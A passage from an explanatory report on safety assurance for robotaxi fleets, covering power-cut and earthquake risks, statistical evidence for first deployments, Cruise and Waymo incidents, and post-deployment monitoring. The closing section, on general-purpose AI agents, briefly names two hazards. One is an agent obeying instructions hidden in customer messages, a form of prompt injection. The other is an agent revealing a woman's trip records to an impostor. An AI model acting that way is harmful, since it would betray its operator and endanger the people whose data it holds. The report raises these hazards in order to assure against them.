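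The three San Francisco threats now fall into different categories. A city-wide power cut has happened, so no robotaxi company can still dismiss it as implausible. The fireworks take place every year on a known date. A major earthquake is also foreseeable, but it could close bridges, cut the mobile network and start fires in the same hour, and nobody can list all the possible combinations of effects. For the first two threats, the authority can ask for a numerical claim, such as how many taxis will be standing in traffic lanes 30 minutes after the power fails. For the earthquake, it can ask only for abilities that would help in almost any disaster. For example, the company could show that it can stop taking passengers within minutes and get its cars off the main roads, and that a firefighter can move a taxi without phoning anyone.

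### Who answers for the power grid

Waymo can reasonably object to some of this. It did not cause the fire or the substation failure, and it attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. Police had to direct traffic at junctions full of ordinary drivers. A KQED broadcast about the blackout attributed the city's vulnerability to both PG&E's old infrastructure and the new fleet. A taxi company can't inspect a substation, and it would be unreasonable to refuse it a licence because the local utility is badly run.

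But the company chose to build a service that needs either working traffic lights or a person to confirm each difficult crossing. Hospitals do not control the grid either, but they keep generators. It is fair to ask the company what its taxis do during a power cut, and it can answer without knowing anything about substations. Human drivers also struggled that evening, but they did not all need permission from the same control room to move.

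A better argument for the narrow view is that reducing stoppages may cause crashes. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation because a dark junction is dangerous, and the company's remedy is to let them cross more decisively. If all 7,000 crossings went without a collision, they would support a claim of at most one collision in about 2,300 crossings, with 95% confidence, assuming the crossings were independent. That is weak evidence for a fleet that might make 7,000 crossings in a day, and it comes from cars that could still ask a person. The case for the new software therefore has to show that both stoppages and collisions stay within limits, because an improvement in one may have made the other worse.

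The averages also favour the narrow view. On the earlier assumptions of 50,000 miles a year per taxi and one death per 100 million miles, crashes involving the 1,000 taxis in Illustration 1 kill one person every two years. Suppose the shared fault delays five emergency calls each time it stops the fleet, and each delay adds a 2% chance of death. That makes 0.1 deaths in 11 years, less than 2% of the deaths from crashes over the same period. On these figures (all invented), a company with limited time should spend nearly all of it on preventing crashes.

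The result changes if the stoppage comes during a disaster. Suppose an earthquake that strikes once in 50 years puts out the traffic lights and strands the fleet in the streets. If the cars delay 500 emergency calls and the same 2% of delayed calls end in a death, ten people die. That averages 0.2 deaths a year, or 40% of the toll from crashes. Systemic risk therefore matters most where the event that stops the cars also increases emergency calls. In December, one robotaxi delayed firefighters on their way to the substation whose failure had put out the traffic lights.

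When the case leaves out these risks, the burden falls on people who never agreed to bear it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, cites an estimate by Cummings that each such obstruction takes about 20 minutes to resolve. In Smith's view, first responders are in effect subsidising the companies.

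### Which dependencies the case should cover

A workable rule is that the company answers for what its own fleet does when a service it relies on fails, and for any obstacle its cars then create. It doesn't answer for keeping that service running. For the taxi company, this gives:

| Dependency | What the case should show | What remains somebody else's job |
|---|---|---|
| Software and maps | A bad update reaches a few taxis first, and staff can withdraw it | Nothing, unless a supplier provides the map |
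| Mobile network | Taxis that lose the connection get out of traffic by themselves | Keeping the masts running |
| Control room | The number of taxis that stop at peak demand, and for how long | Nothing |
| Power and traffic lights | Taxis clear dark junctions when nobody answers, and keep enough charge to reach a parking place | Repairing the grid |
| Streets and crowds | Taxis leave the area before an event, and recovery crews can reach any that remain | Announcing road closures in time |
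| Emergency services | A person answers within 30 seconds, and taxis obey orders to avoid an area | Sending those orders in a form that the company can use |

The last row needs cooperation from both the city and the operator. At the March hearing, San Francisco's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to that at the hearing. The case should name who has agreed to send these notices, as it should for road works.

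The company can test several of these claims before a disaster happens. At four in the morning, it could have all fifty taxis each send twelve dummy requests an hour and measure how long the staff take to answer. Fifty taxis would need only five people, so the test might go well. The company should then repeat the test with the number of taxis it hopes to run in two years.

No single company's case can cover the combined effect of several fleets. If three companies each persuade the authority that the city can cope with fifty stopped taxis, the same power cut may stop 150. The companies may also rent capacity from the same mobile network or rely on the same towing firm, and they and their assessors may not know it. Only the authority sees all three cases, so it has to add up the stopped taxis and make sure that shared tow trucks are counted only once.

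## What evidence is enough for a first deployment

The best evidence that a driverless taxi service is safe comes from running one, but the city's transport authority has to decide whether to allow it before that evidence exists. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, because only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty, which is too great to justify deployment with high confidence. The paper proposes letting a company go ahead if it can show that it *expects* acceptable safety. Validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and a sound safety culture would have to compensate for the wide margin of error in that expectation.

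### How far a car would have to drive

Miles follow the same arithmetic as the 30,000 encounters at crossings. If a car has a fixed chance $F$ of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$, or very nearly $e^{-Fn}$. For confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $F$, this chance must be no more than $1-C$, which gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made this calculation famous. It used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021). The company's fifty taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 110 years.

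NHTSA's estimate for 2024 is higher, at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is no worse than this higher rate takes less driving, so the required distance falls to 250 million miles. One fatal crash during the run would raise the original requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

It is much harder to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles of driving. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would kill about 43 people over that distance.

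No company has waited for such figures before deploying. When Waymo was expanding its driverless service around Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven just over 20 million miles since 2009, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Most of those miles were driven with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Even if all of them had been driverless and free of deaths, they would have given only 20% confidence that the cars matched the death rate for human driving.

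Claims about more common events need far less driving. If human drivers injure someone once in a million miles, 3 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the taxis match them, and the fifty taxis could drive that in about 14 months. But a car that avoids minor collisions may still handle rare, deadly situations badly, so the company can't infer the taxis' fatality rate from their injury rate alone.

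### What a clean record leaves out

When a safety driver brakes, it is hard to tell what the car would have done alone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on how they model the reactions of other road users. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in Waymo's 2020 data, 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if an operator had not taken over.

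Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in "disengagements", the occasions when a driver takes over from the car, useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Drivers may take over less often because the car has improved, but also because the company chose easier routes or the drivers have grown more trusting.

The formula assumes that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when this assumption is in doubt, confidence can eventually fall as a failure-free record gets longer. A very long run without failures may mean that the car rarely fails, but it may also mean that outcomes come in long streaks, and the next streak could be of failures. A record with a few scattered failures can therefore justify more confidence than a record with none.

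For test results to be good evidence, hazards must also occur about as often in testing as they will in service. Deliberate attacks don't meet this condition, because an attacker can wait until the fleet is large enough to be worth attacking. This is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues thought a "drive to safety" strategy was unlikely to succeed by itself.

Finally, the car and its surroundings must stay the same. On a strict reading, new software or a new city resets the count to zero. If the taxi company updated its software every month, no version would accumulate more than about 210,000 miles.

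### Starting from a belief

Besides its test results, the company has evidence from how it designed the car, what its simulations showed and how thoroughly it checked the safety monitor. Bayesian inference combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one, and when a record contains no failures, the details of the prior can determine the answer.

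Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest, as in the Sizewell B calculation. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, she states a confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering target $\varepsilon$, and wants to know how confident she may be in a weaker claim $p$ after $n$ clean miles. In the worst case, if the car meets the target, it only just does so. If it misses the target, its rate is just above $p$, where it is unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect. For very small rates, her confidence $C$ is then given by

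$$\frac{C}{1-C} \approx \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)\,n}$$

The left side is the odds after the test that the claim is true. The first factor on the right is the odds before the test, and the second is how much a clean record raises them.

In the paper's main example, $p$ is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the target is a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets the target. Her odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to improve them by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, instead of the 275 million needed without a prior. If she starts out only 10% sure, her odds must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than without a prior.

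The saving therefore comes from the belief, and so does the danger. Suppose the company drives its 69 million clean miles and reports 95% confidence, but a better-informed assessor would have started with less:

| Justified belief that the car meets the target, before the test | Justified confidence after 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 19% |

The clean record looks the same in each row, so the authority could not detect the mistake from it. At the scale of a first deployment, the record also adds little confidence. If fifty taxis drive for a year without a death, confidence in the first row's case rises from 90% to 90.2%.

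A 90% belief that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is also very strong. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such beliefs on a well-verified safety monitor and on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. This works better for reactor protection than for driverless cars, because too few driverless designs have long records. Simulation can add support if its results are credible, which the UN rules require manufacturers to show.

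The method is more practical when failures are less serious. If a slow farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and the engineers are 90% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 without the prior. But the method can never support a claim better than the target $\varepsilon$, and after 43 deaths it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim of 20% improvement, while the RAND method requires 5 billion.

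### Taking the record to another city

Few companies would throw away a good record when they move to a new city or update their software. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the assessor state how sure she is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Suppose the cars have already driven 69 million clean miles in City A, and the company wants 95% confidence that they match human drivers in City B:

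| Confidence that City B is no worse | Clean miles still needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With 20% doubt, the company would do better to ignore City A and start again from its original 90% belief about the car, which requires only 69 million miles. Ignoring City A can reduce the requirement because the two calculations start from different beliefs. In the table, the assessor believes that the car meets its target in City A, and knows only that City B is probably no worse. A very large record in City A can even weaken the case for City B, because it begins to suggest that City A is unusually easy.

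In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the same idea to the seasons. They criticize companies for tending to either reuse all their old evidence or discard it. In their example, cars with a winter record move into summer, when difficult conditions make up 9% of driving situations instead of 14%. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse, a thousand clean winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. However long the winter record is, it cannot raise confidence beyond a fixed limit.

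The taxi company has only summer logs and no good reason to think that winter is no worse, so this method would give its record very little weight. The seasonal example also assumes that the software doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues apply their table to new software versions too, but then somebody must justify being 99% sure that an update made nothing worse.

### Growing in steps

A first deployment can be short, and claims about a short period are easier to support. Suppose the authority wants less than a 5% chance that the taxis cause a death in their first six months. Fifty taxis will drive 1.25 million miles in that time, so the death rate may be as high as 4 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. Showing even that rate through test driving alone would still take 73 million miles, so the company needs other evidence as well.

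Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further a car can operate at each step, given its safe operation so far. The assessor states the probability that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap. She can define a mishap as a fatal crash, any crash or a dangerous near miss. After a period without mishaps, the method gives her the longest further period for which she can be, say, 95% confident that there will be none. The worst case is a fault that causes mishaps rarely enough to have gone unnoticed so far but often enough to cause one in the next period.

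| Next period, compared with all operation so far | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

The last row shows the limit. Somebody who wants assurance far beyond her experience must already have nearly all of it at the start.

In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 80% confident in a new car for public roads and wants 90% confidence that each new stage will pass without a mishap. Her prior allows each stage to be three times as long as all previous operation. If one car drives for a month without a mishap, three cars may drive for the next month. That makes four car-months, which would justify twelve more, but the company runs only nine cars in the third month. After thirteen car-months without a mishap, the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

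Bootstrapping is weakest in the first month, when there is no record and the assessor has only her 80% belief. The worst-case chance of a mishap that month is therefore 20%, twice what she accepts later. An authority can use bootstrapping to decide how fast to expand, but not to justify removing the safety driver from the first car. One remedy is to keep the driver in that car and count anything the car would have done wrong as a mishap, though that is hard to determine.

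If the prior is wrong, the later steps are wrong too. In one row, a 92% belief justifies a next period five times as long as past operation. If the evidence supports only a 50% belief, the worst-case chance of a mishap in that period is about 35%, not 5%. The next period should have been one fifth as long as past operation, which is 1/25 of the period the company chose.

The faster a fleet grows, the sooner it uses up the operating time that its evidence justifies. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that run for two years on a restricted site, such as a factory, without a mishap. With a 92% prior, those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use these up, but a company that adds ten vehicles a month would do so in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period of assurance falls to a little over fifteen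 months at its shortest, then lengthens again as the company gathers new evidence, as long as nothing goes wrong.

Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of such a vehicle, because its task is simple and its design rarely changes. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early stage. Their example with the nine cars treats a very low failure rate as zero, which is reasonable for about a million kilometres, the distance fifty taxis would drive in three months. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up, even though an acceptable car may have bad luck. A car that averages one mishap per 100 million miles still has a 10% chance of having one in the first 10 million. The authority and the company should therefore agree before the launch what will happen after the first serious crash.

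Expanding a service because nobody has been hurt so far is also morally questionable, because it makes pedestrians part of a test they did not agree to. A company could instead use its safety case to predict things it can measure early, such as how often a taxi brakes late or requests help from the control room, and expand only while the predictions hold. If a taxi brakes late ten times as often as predicted, the company has a reason to stop, and it can discover this within days and without an injury.

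*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) proposes a similar but less mathematical "crawl, walk, run" approach for autonomous vessels. A vessel would begin in a narrow operating area under close human control. As evidence accumulates, its operator would relax the limits and hand over more decisions, first letting the software propose actions for a person to authorise and later letting it act alone. The evidence must become more rigorous at each step, because each step removes a person who might have caught a mistake.

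Barker and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, also sort AI by how well engineers can assure it. For the most difficult class, such as a controller that keeps learning at sea, there is not yet an accepted way to reduce the risk enough. They advise against using such AI alone for safety functions, and suggest restricting where it operates, having a simpler system check it, and giving it a safe fallback. They do not give a rule for when a vessel may take the next step. An operator could combine their stages with the calculation by Bishop and colleagues, but would first have to allow for the change in the vessel's task, because a thousand hours in which a person approved every manoeuvre is weak evidence about a vessel that steers by itself.

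### How companies decide

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides when to deploy. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before each deployment in a new environment or under new conditions. Afterwards, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it used to approve the deployment. A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out criteria for approving a new software release, including predicted collisions and cybersecurity, and discusses who should take part in the decision.

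These papers explain which questions Waymo asks, but the company has not published the thresholds a release must meet or the full results for any release. It has commercial reasons for withholding them, and a published threshold might also tempt engineers to aim for the number. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Waymo has ever relaxed a criterion to meet a launch date.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora declared the case complete for its route between Dallas and Houston and began driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. By then its lorries had driven about 3 million miles under supervision, roughly 1% of the distance Kalra and Paddock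 calculated would be needed. The decision to launch must therefore have rested almost entirely on the rest of the case, for which most of the evidence is not public.

Texas did not then require a state permit for such a service, so no state official had to read the case before the launch. Within weeks PACCAR, which makes the lorries, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the lorry didn't need a person there. In California, by contrast, either the DMV or the Public Utilities Commission can refuse a robotaxi company a permit.

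The taxi company should say in its case who in the company can stop the launch, and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch. It should also give the authority its thresholds before running the final tests, so that the company cannot adjust them to fit the results. The authority can keep the thresholds confidential.

### What the records show

Waymo's cars have now driven enough to be compared with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) examined the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with human benchmarks for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95% interval: 87% to 99%). Their overall rates of injury crashes and of crashes that set off an airbag were also significantly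 lower.

Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The crashes come from reports that federal rules require companies to file, so other researchers can check that part of the calculation. Choosing the human benchmark takes more judgement, partly because human drivers do not report every minor crash, but an effect this large would remain even if the benchmark had a fairly large error. The study is good evidence that these cars injured fewer people on these roads than human drivers would have. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, since even 56.7 million miles without a death would give only 46% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate.

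Waymo could not have used this comparison to justify its first deployment, because the comparison depends on data from that deployment. Nor does it show that the original decision was well founded, since a company can take an unjustified risk and be lucky. Even an excellent safety case does not rule out a fatal crash in the first week.

In 2023 Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, reported that over their first million driverless miles its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

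The car dragged the woman while carrying out a safety manoeuvre. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic or, in safety-case terms, reach a minimal risk condition. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

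More test driving would probably not have exposed the fault. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had travelled about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of exposing the fault over that distance was between 5% and 39%. A hazard analysis would have had a better chance of finding it, because an engineer can ask "When would it be dangerous to pull over?" without any test driving.

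Cruise's handling of regulators did even more damage to its business. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, found that employees had played officials a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not point out. A poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

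Every argument for expanding a first deployment in steps depends on the authority hearing about mishaps. If a company can leave out the worst part of a crash, its record will look better than it is and the next step will look safer than it is. Before the launch, the authority could test whether the company will disclose everything by picking a near miss from the trial at random and asking for the complete video, the sensor logs and a written explanation within 24 hours.

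A city considering its first robotaxis can learn different things from these records, depending on who applies. If Waymo applies, its record is relevant to the extent that the new streets resemble the ones it already drives. The record is fairly good evidence about collisions at ordinary junctions and much poorer evidence about trams or snow. New places still bring surprises, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. If a different company applies, Waymo's record shows that a driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers, but it is no evidence that this company's fleet will be. If the city compares the newcomer only with fleets still on the road, it also leaves out Cruise, whose robotaxis no longer operate.

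## Whether the first approval must also cover later change

Engineers disagree about whether the first assurance case must cover changes that happen after approval. If the authority approves the taxi service in spring, then by winter the company will have updated its software several times, the city will have moved some crossings, and somebody may have found a new way to attack the cars.

On one view, deployment is a single decision about the system as it stands, followed by ordinary supervision. American vehicle law works roughly this way, with manufacturers certifying their own vehicles and the road safety agency NHTSA investigating defects after they appear. Bloomfield and colleagues instead think people need confidence *before* deployment in how the service will adapt to a changing environment, new threats and failures.

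Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an autonomous vehicle will eventually fail however well its developers work, because no single organisation fully controls or understands it. For example, a supplier may update a learned component without the developers knowing what the update does. They therefore treat "the service will still perform as required next year" as a claim about the system's life cycle, which includes everything people do to build, run, repair and change the system. Much of the evidence has to cover who in the company looks for problems, who can order a change, and how long a change takes.

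### Open systems dependability

An open system is one whose structure and boundaries keep changing. IEC's *Open systems dependability* (2018), the standard IEC 62853, sets requirements for the life cycles of such systems. It organises them into four *process views*, each of which draws together the engineering and management work that serves one purpose:

| Process view | Purpose | Example for the taxis |
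|---|---|---|
| Consensus building | Reach explicit agreements, and enough common understanding to cope with events the agreements don't cover | The company and the authority agree how many failures at crossings will stop the service |
| Accountability achievement | Settle in advance what follows if somebody breaks an agreement, including remedies | A named manager must report the breach, and the company compensates anyone it harmed |
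| Failure response | Prepare automatic and human responses, and learn from each failure | A taxi stops, staff recover it, and engineers receive the recordings |
| Change accommodation | Keep the system fit for its purpose as requirements and surroundings change | The company reviews its claims before a new tram line opens |

IEC includes an example template for a case, with a separate argument for each view.

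The TIGARS template's three claims about the future come from this approach: the company detects the need for a change and someone is responsible for dealing with it, the agreed change is adequate, and the company carries it out. Each can fail without the others. The taxi company might notice that its cars brake late in rain but choose a repair that doesn't work. Or it might choose a good repair but forget to install it on six cars in the depot.

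An attacker who took over the update system could send harmful software to all fifty taxis, so the company has to protect that system and keep its defences up to date.

Bloomfield and colleagues outline a workflow model in which a change moves to the next stage only with evidence that it meets the conditions for that stage. The model allows a company to restore service quickly after a failure while its engineers separately develop a version that prevents a recurrence. In 2020 the framework for the evidence was still being planned. Their study of an imaginary parcel service covered only failure response, and it left some requirements open, including flexibility in responding to failures, because only operation could show whether the service met them. A first assurance case can therefore show that a company has prepared for change, but not how well it will respond.

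### One indicator, from threshold to revised claim

UL 4600 provides a more practical tool, the *safety performance indicator*, which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the company can identify which claim it can no longer support, whereas from a rise in complaints per thousand trips it could conclude only that something is wrong with the service.

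The fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, so the claim that a taxi fails to give way at most once in 10,000 encounters allows an average of seven failures a week. Some weeks will be worse by chance, so the company sets its alarm threshold at 15 failures a week. If failures are independent and occur at exactly the permitted rate, each week has about a 0.6% chance of reaching the threshold, which means roughly one false alarm every three years. If the true failure rate doubles, that chance rises to 43%, so on average the company will notice in the third week.

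What follows might look like this (the figures are invented):

1. In November, the weekly count reaches 19.
2. Staff find that 14 of the failures happened on wet streets after dark. The assumption that the summer logs resembled later encounters is therefore false.
3. The same evening, the company stops running taxis on wet streets after dark.
4. It narrows the claim to "In daylight, or on dry streets, a taxi fails to give way at most once in 10,000 encounters." The other five failures are within this limit.
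5. Engineers improve the pedestrian detector. To restore the original claim with 95% confidence, they need 30,000 encounters without a failure on wet streets after dark. If a tenth of the fleet's encounters happen in those conditions, this takes about a month with safety drivers in all fifty cars.

All this depends on the company finding out about the failures. A detector that misses a pedestrian will not record the miss, so the company needs an independent count, perhaps from cameras at a sample of crossings or from slower software that reviews the day's recordings overnight. It also needs separate thresholds for unusual conditions, because a tenfold increase in failures in heavy rain might barely change the weekly total.

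UN News reports that the UN rules require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and to fit each vehicle with a system that stores safety-relevant data. An authority can use this data to check manufacturers' reports. According to the session reports published with UNECE's proposal, some countries wanted the guidance on interpreting the rules finished early, but others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

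Indicators reveal problems only after they occur on the road, but the taxi company can check a software update before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears. For each update, the company could list the claims whose evidence came from the old version and justify each one again, by repeating the tests or by showing that the change cannot affect them. It should do the same when the fleet grows, since Waymo's confirmation requests were manageable with a small fleet but overwhelmed staff when the fleet was large.

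### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

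Waymo explained the cause in a filing with its regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus and moved off. By this account, the danger came from combining the new prediction method with an older feature, so engineers who tested each separately could easily have missed it.

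The three TIGARS claims help to explain what went wrong. The first is that the company detects the need for a change. Waymo's field monitoring identified the first event, which the company later judged to have happened on 22 September, but Waymo does not say when the monitoring identified it. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rising rate of such events and found the cause.

People outside Waymo were also finding incidents. On the same day in September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. A media report of this led the agency to open an inquiry on 17 October (NHTSA (2025), *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In Austin, the school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo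 School Bus Incidents* notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on bystanders. Other cities may have had similar incidents that nobody recorded.

The claim that the company carries out the agreed change seems to be true. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule and had installed it on every affected car by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

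The change did not stop the cars from passing buses. The school district's lawyer complained that five violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars were still waiting for the fix, so those five are weak evidence. An incident on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American accident investigation board, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

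The recall had dealt with a fault in the driving software, but this time a person gave the wrong answer. A claim that covered only the software could have remained true while the service did what the recall was supposed to prevent. The indicator should therefore count every illegal pass, whatever caused it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with the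 new one. The investigation board has not published a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

Neither side's statement shows how well the fix worked. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the ten months after it. Most would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo's clean record since March is also weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to notice the offence. The missing figure is the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which NHTSA requested in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). That figure would also help settle how the cars compare with human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while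 Waymo says they did better than humans.

### Monitoring in place of evidence

The school-bus example could be used to argue for a single approval decision. Supervision revealed the problem, a recall followed, and Waymo reports no collisions from the fault. Nobody preparing the first assurance case could have predicted a mistake in a release that had not yet been written.

But a sound first decision would not have covered that release. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault. Koopman points out that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. A company that changes its software every few weeks therefore needs to show how it controls those changes.

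The more serious objection is that a company can offer a promise to monitor in place of evidence it should have gathered first. Waymo had field monitoring, a committee that could order urgent fixes and a safety board that decided on recalls. These arrangements would have looked like good support for all three claims, yet the cars kept passing buses after the fix. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a fault is fixed.

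He also criticises Waymo for refusing the district's request to stop driving at school times. Children at bus stops bore the risk while the company worked on its repair. Waymo had a way to reduce the danger: when its cars had trouble with flooded roads and freeway construction zones, it restricted where they could drive before it had a permanent repair. The first assurance case should state when the company will impose such a restriction, because once a problem appears the company will be under commercial pressure to keep driving.

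Monitoring is a reasonable way to handle hazards that nobody could have tested for in advance, but a company can test for stopped school buses. It can hire a bus and test every release on a private road, with the remote staff taking part. It should still do this if it expands the fleet in steps to limit the harm from a mistake.

The authority can also test the monitoring before the launch. It could stage ten failures to give way, hide them in a week of trial recordings without telling the reviewers, and measure how many they find and how soon the person who can stop the service hears about them. If the reviewers find only six, a count of nine failures in a week probably means that about fifteen occurred, and the company should lower its threshold to nine until its reviewers improve.

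## Whether the same contents can be required of general-purpose AI agents

The taxi company can stage failures at crossings because it knows its taxis will meet them, but the developer of a general-purpose AI agent cannot know what situations its customers' agents will face. Such an agent is a large AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer on which it can run programs. One customer may use it to answer complaints and another to rewrite a hospital's software.

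Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a general-purpose model poses a difficulty beyond those of verifying any learned component. Its applications may not exist yet, so its developer cannot specify the environment, requirements or hazards in advance. Whoever builds the application must therefore carry out the first five of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight engineering steps. Similarly, the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

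Suppose the taxi company uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the trip, refunds up to €30 and writes to the passenger. The company can now take those five steps. The environment includes the inbox, the trip records, the payment system and the passengers, some of whom lie. One hazard is that a violent man poses as his former partner and asks where her taxi took her last night. The model's developer could hardly have listed this hazard, because it exists only where the agent can read trip records.

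But the company did not train the model and cannot see inside it, so it needs the developer's help. Bloomfield and Rushby ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to application builders. One such claim might be that the model obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message at most once in 10,000 attempts. The company could use that claim if it can show that the messages it receives resemble the ones in the test.

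### Representative cases and worst cases

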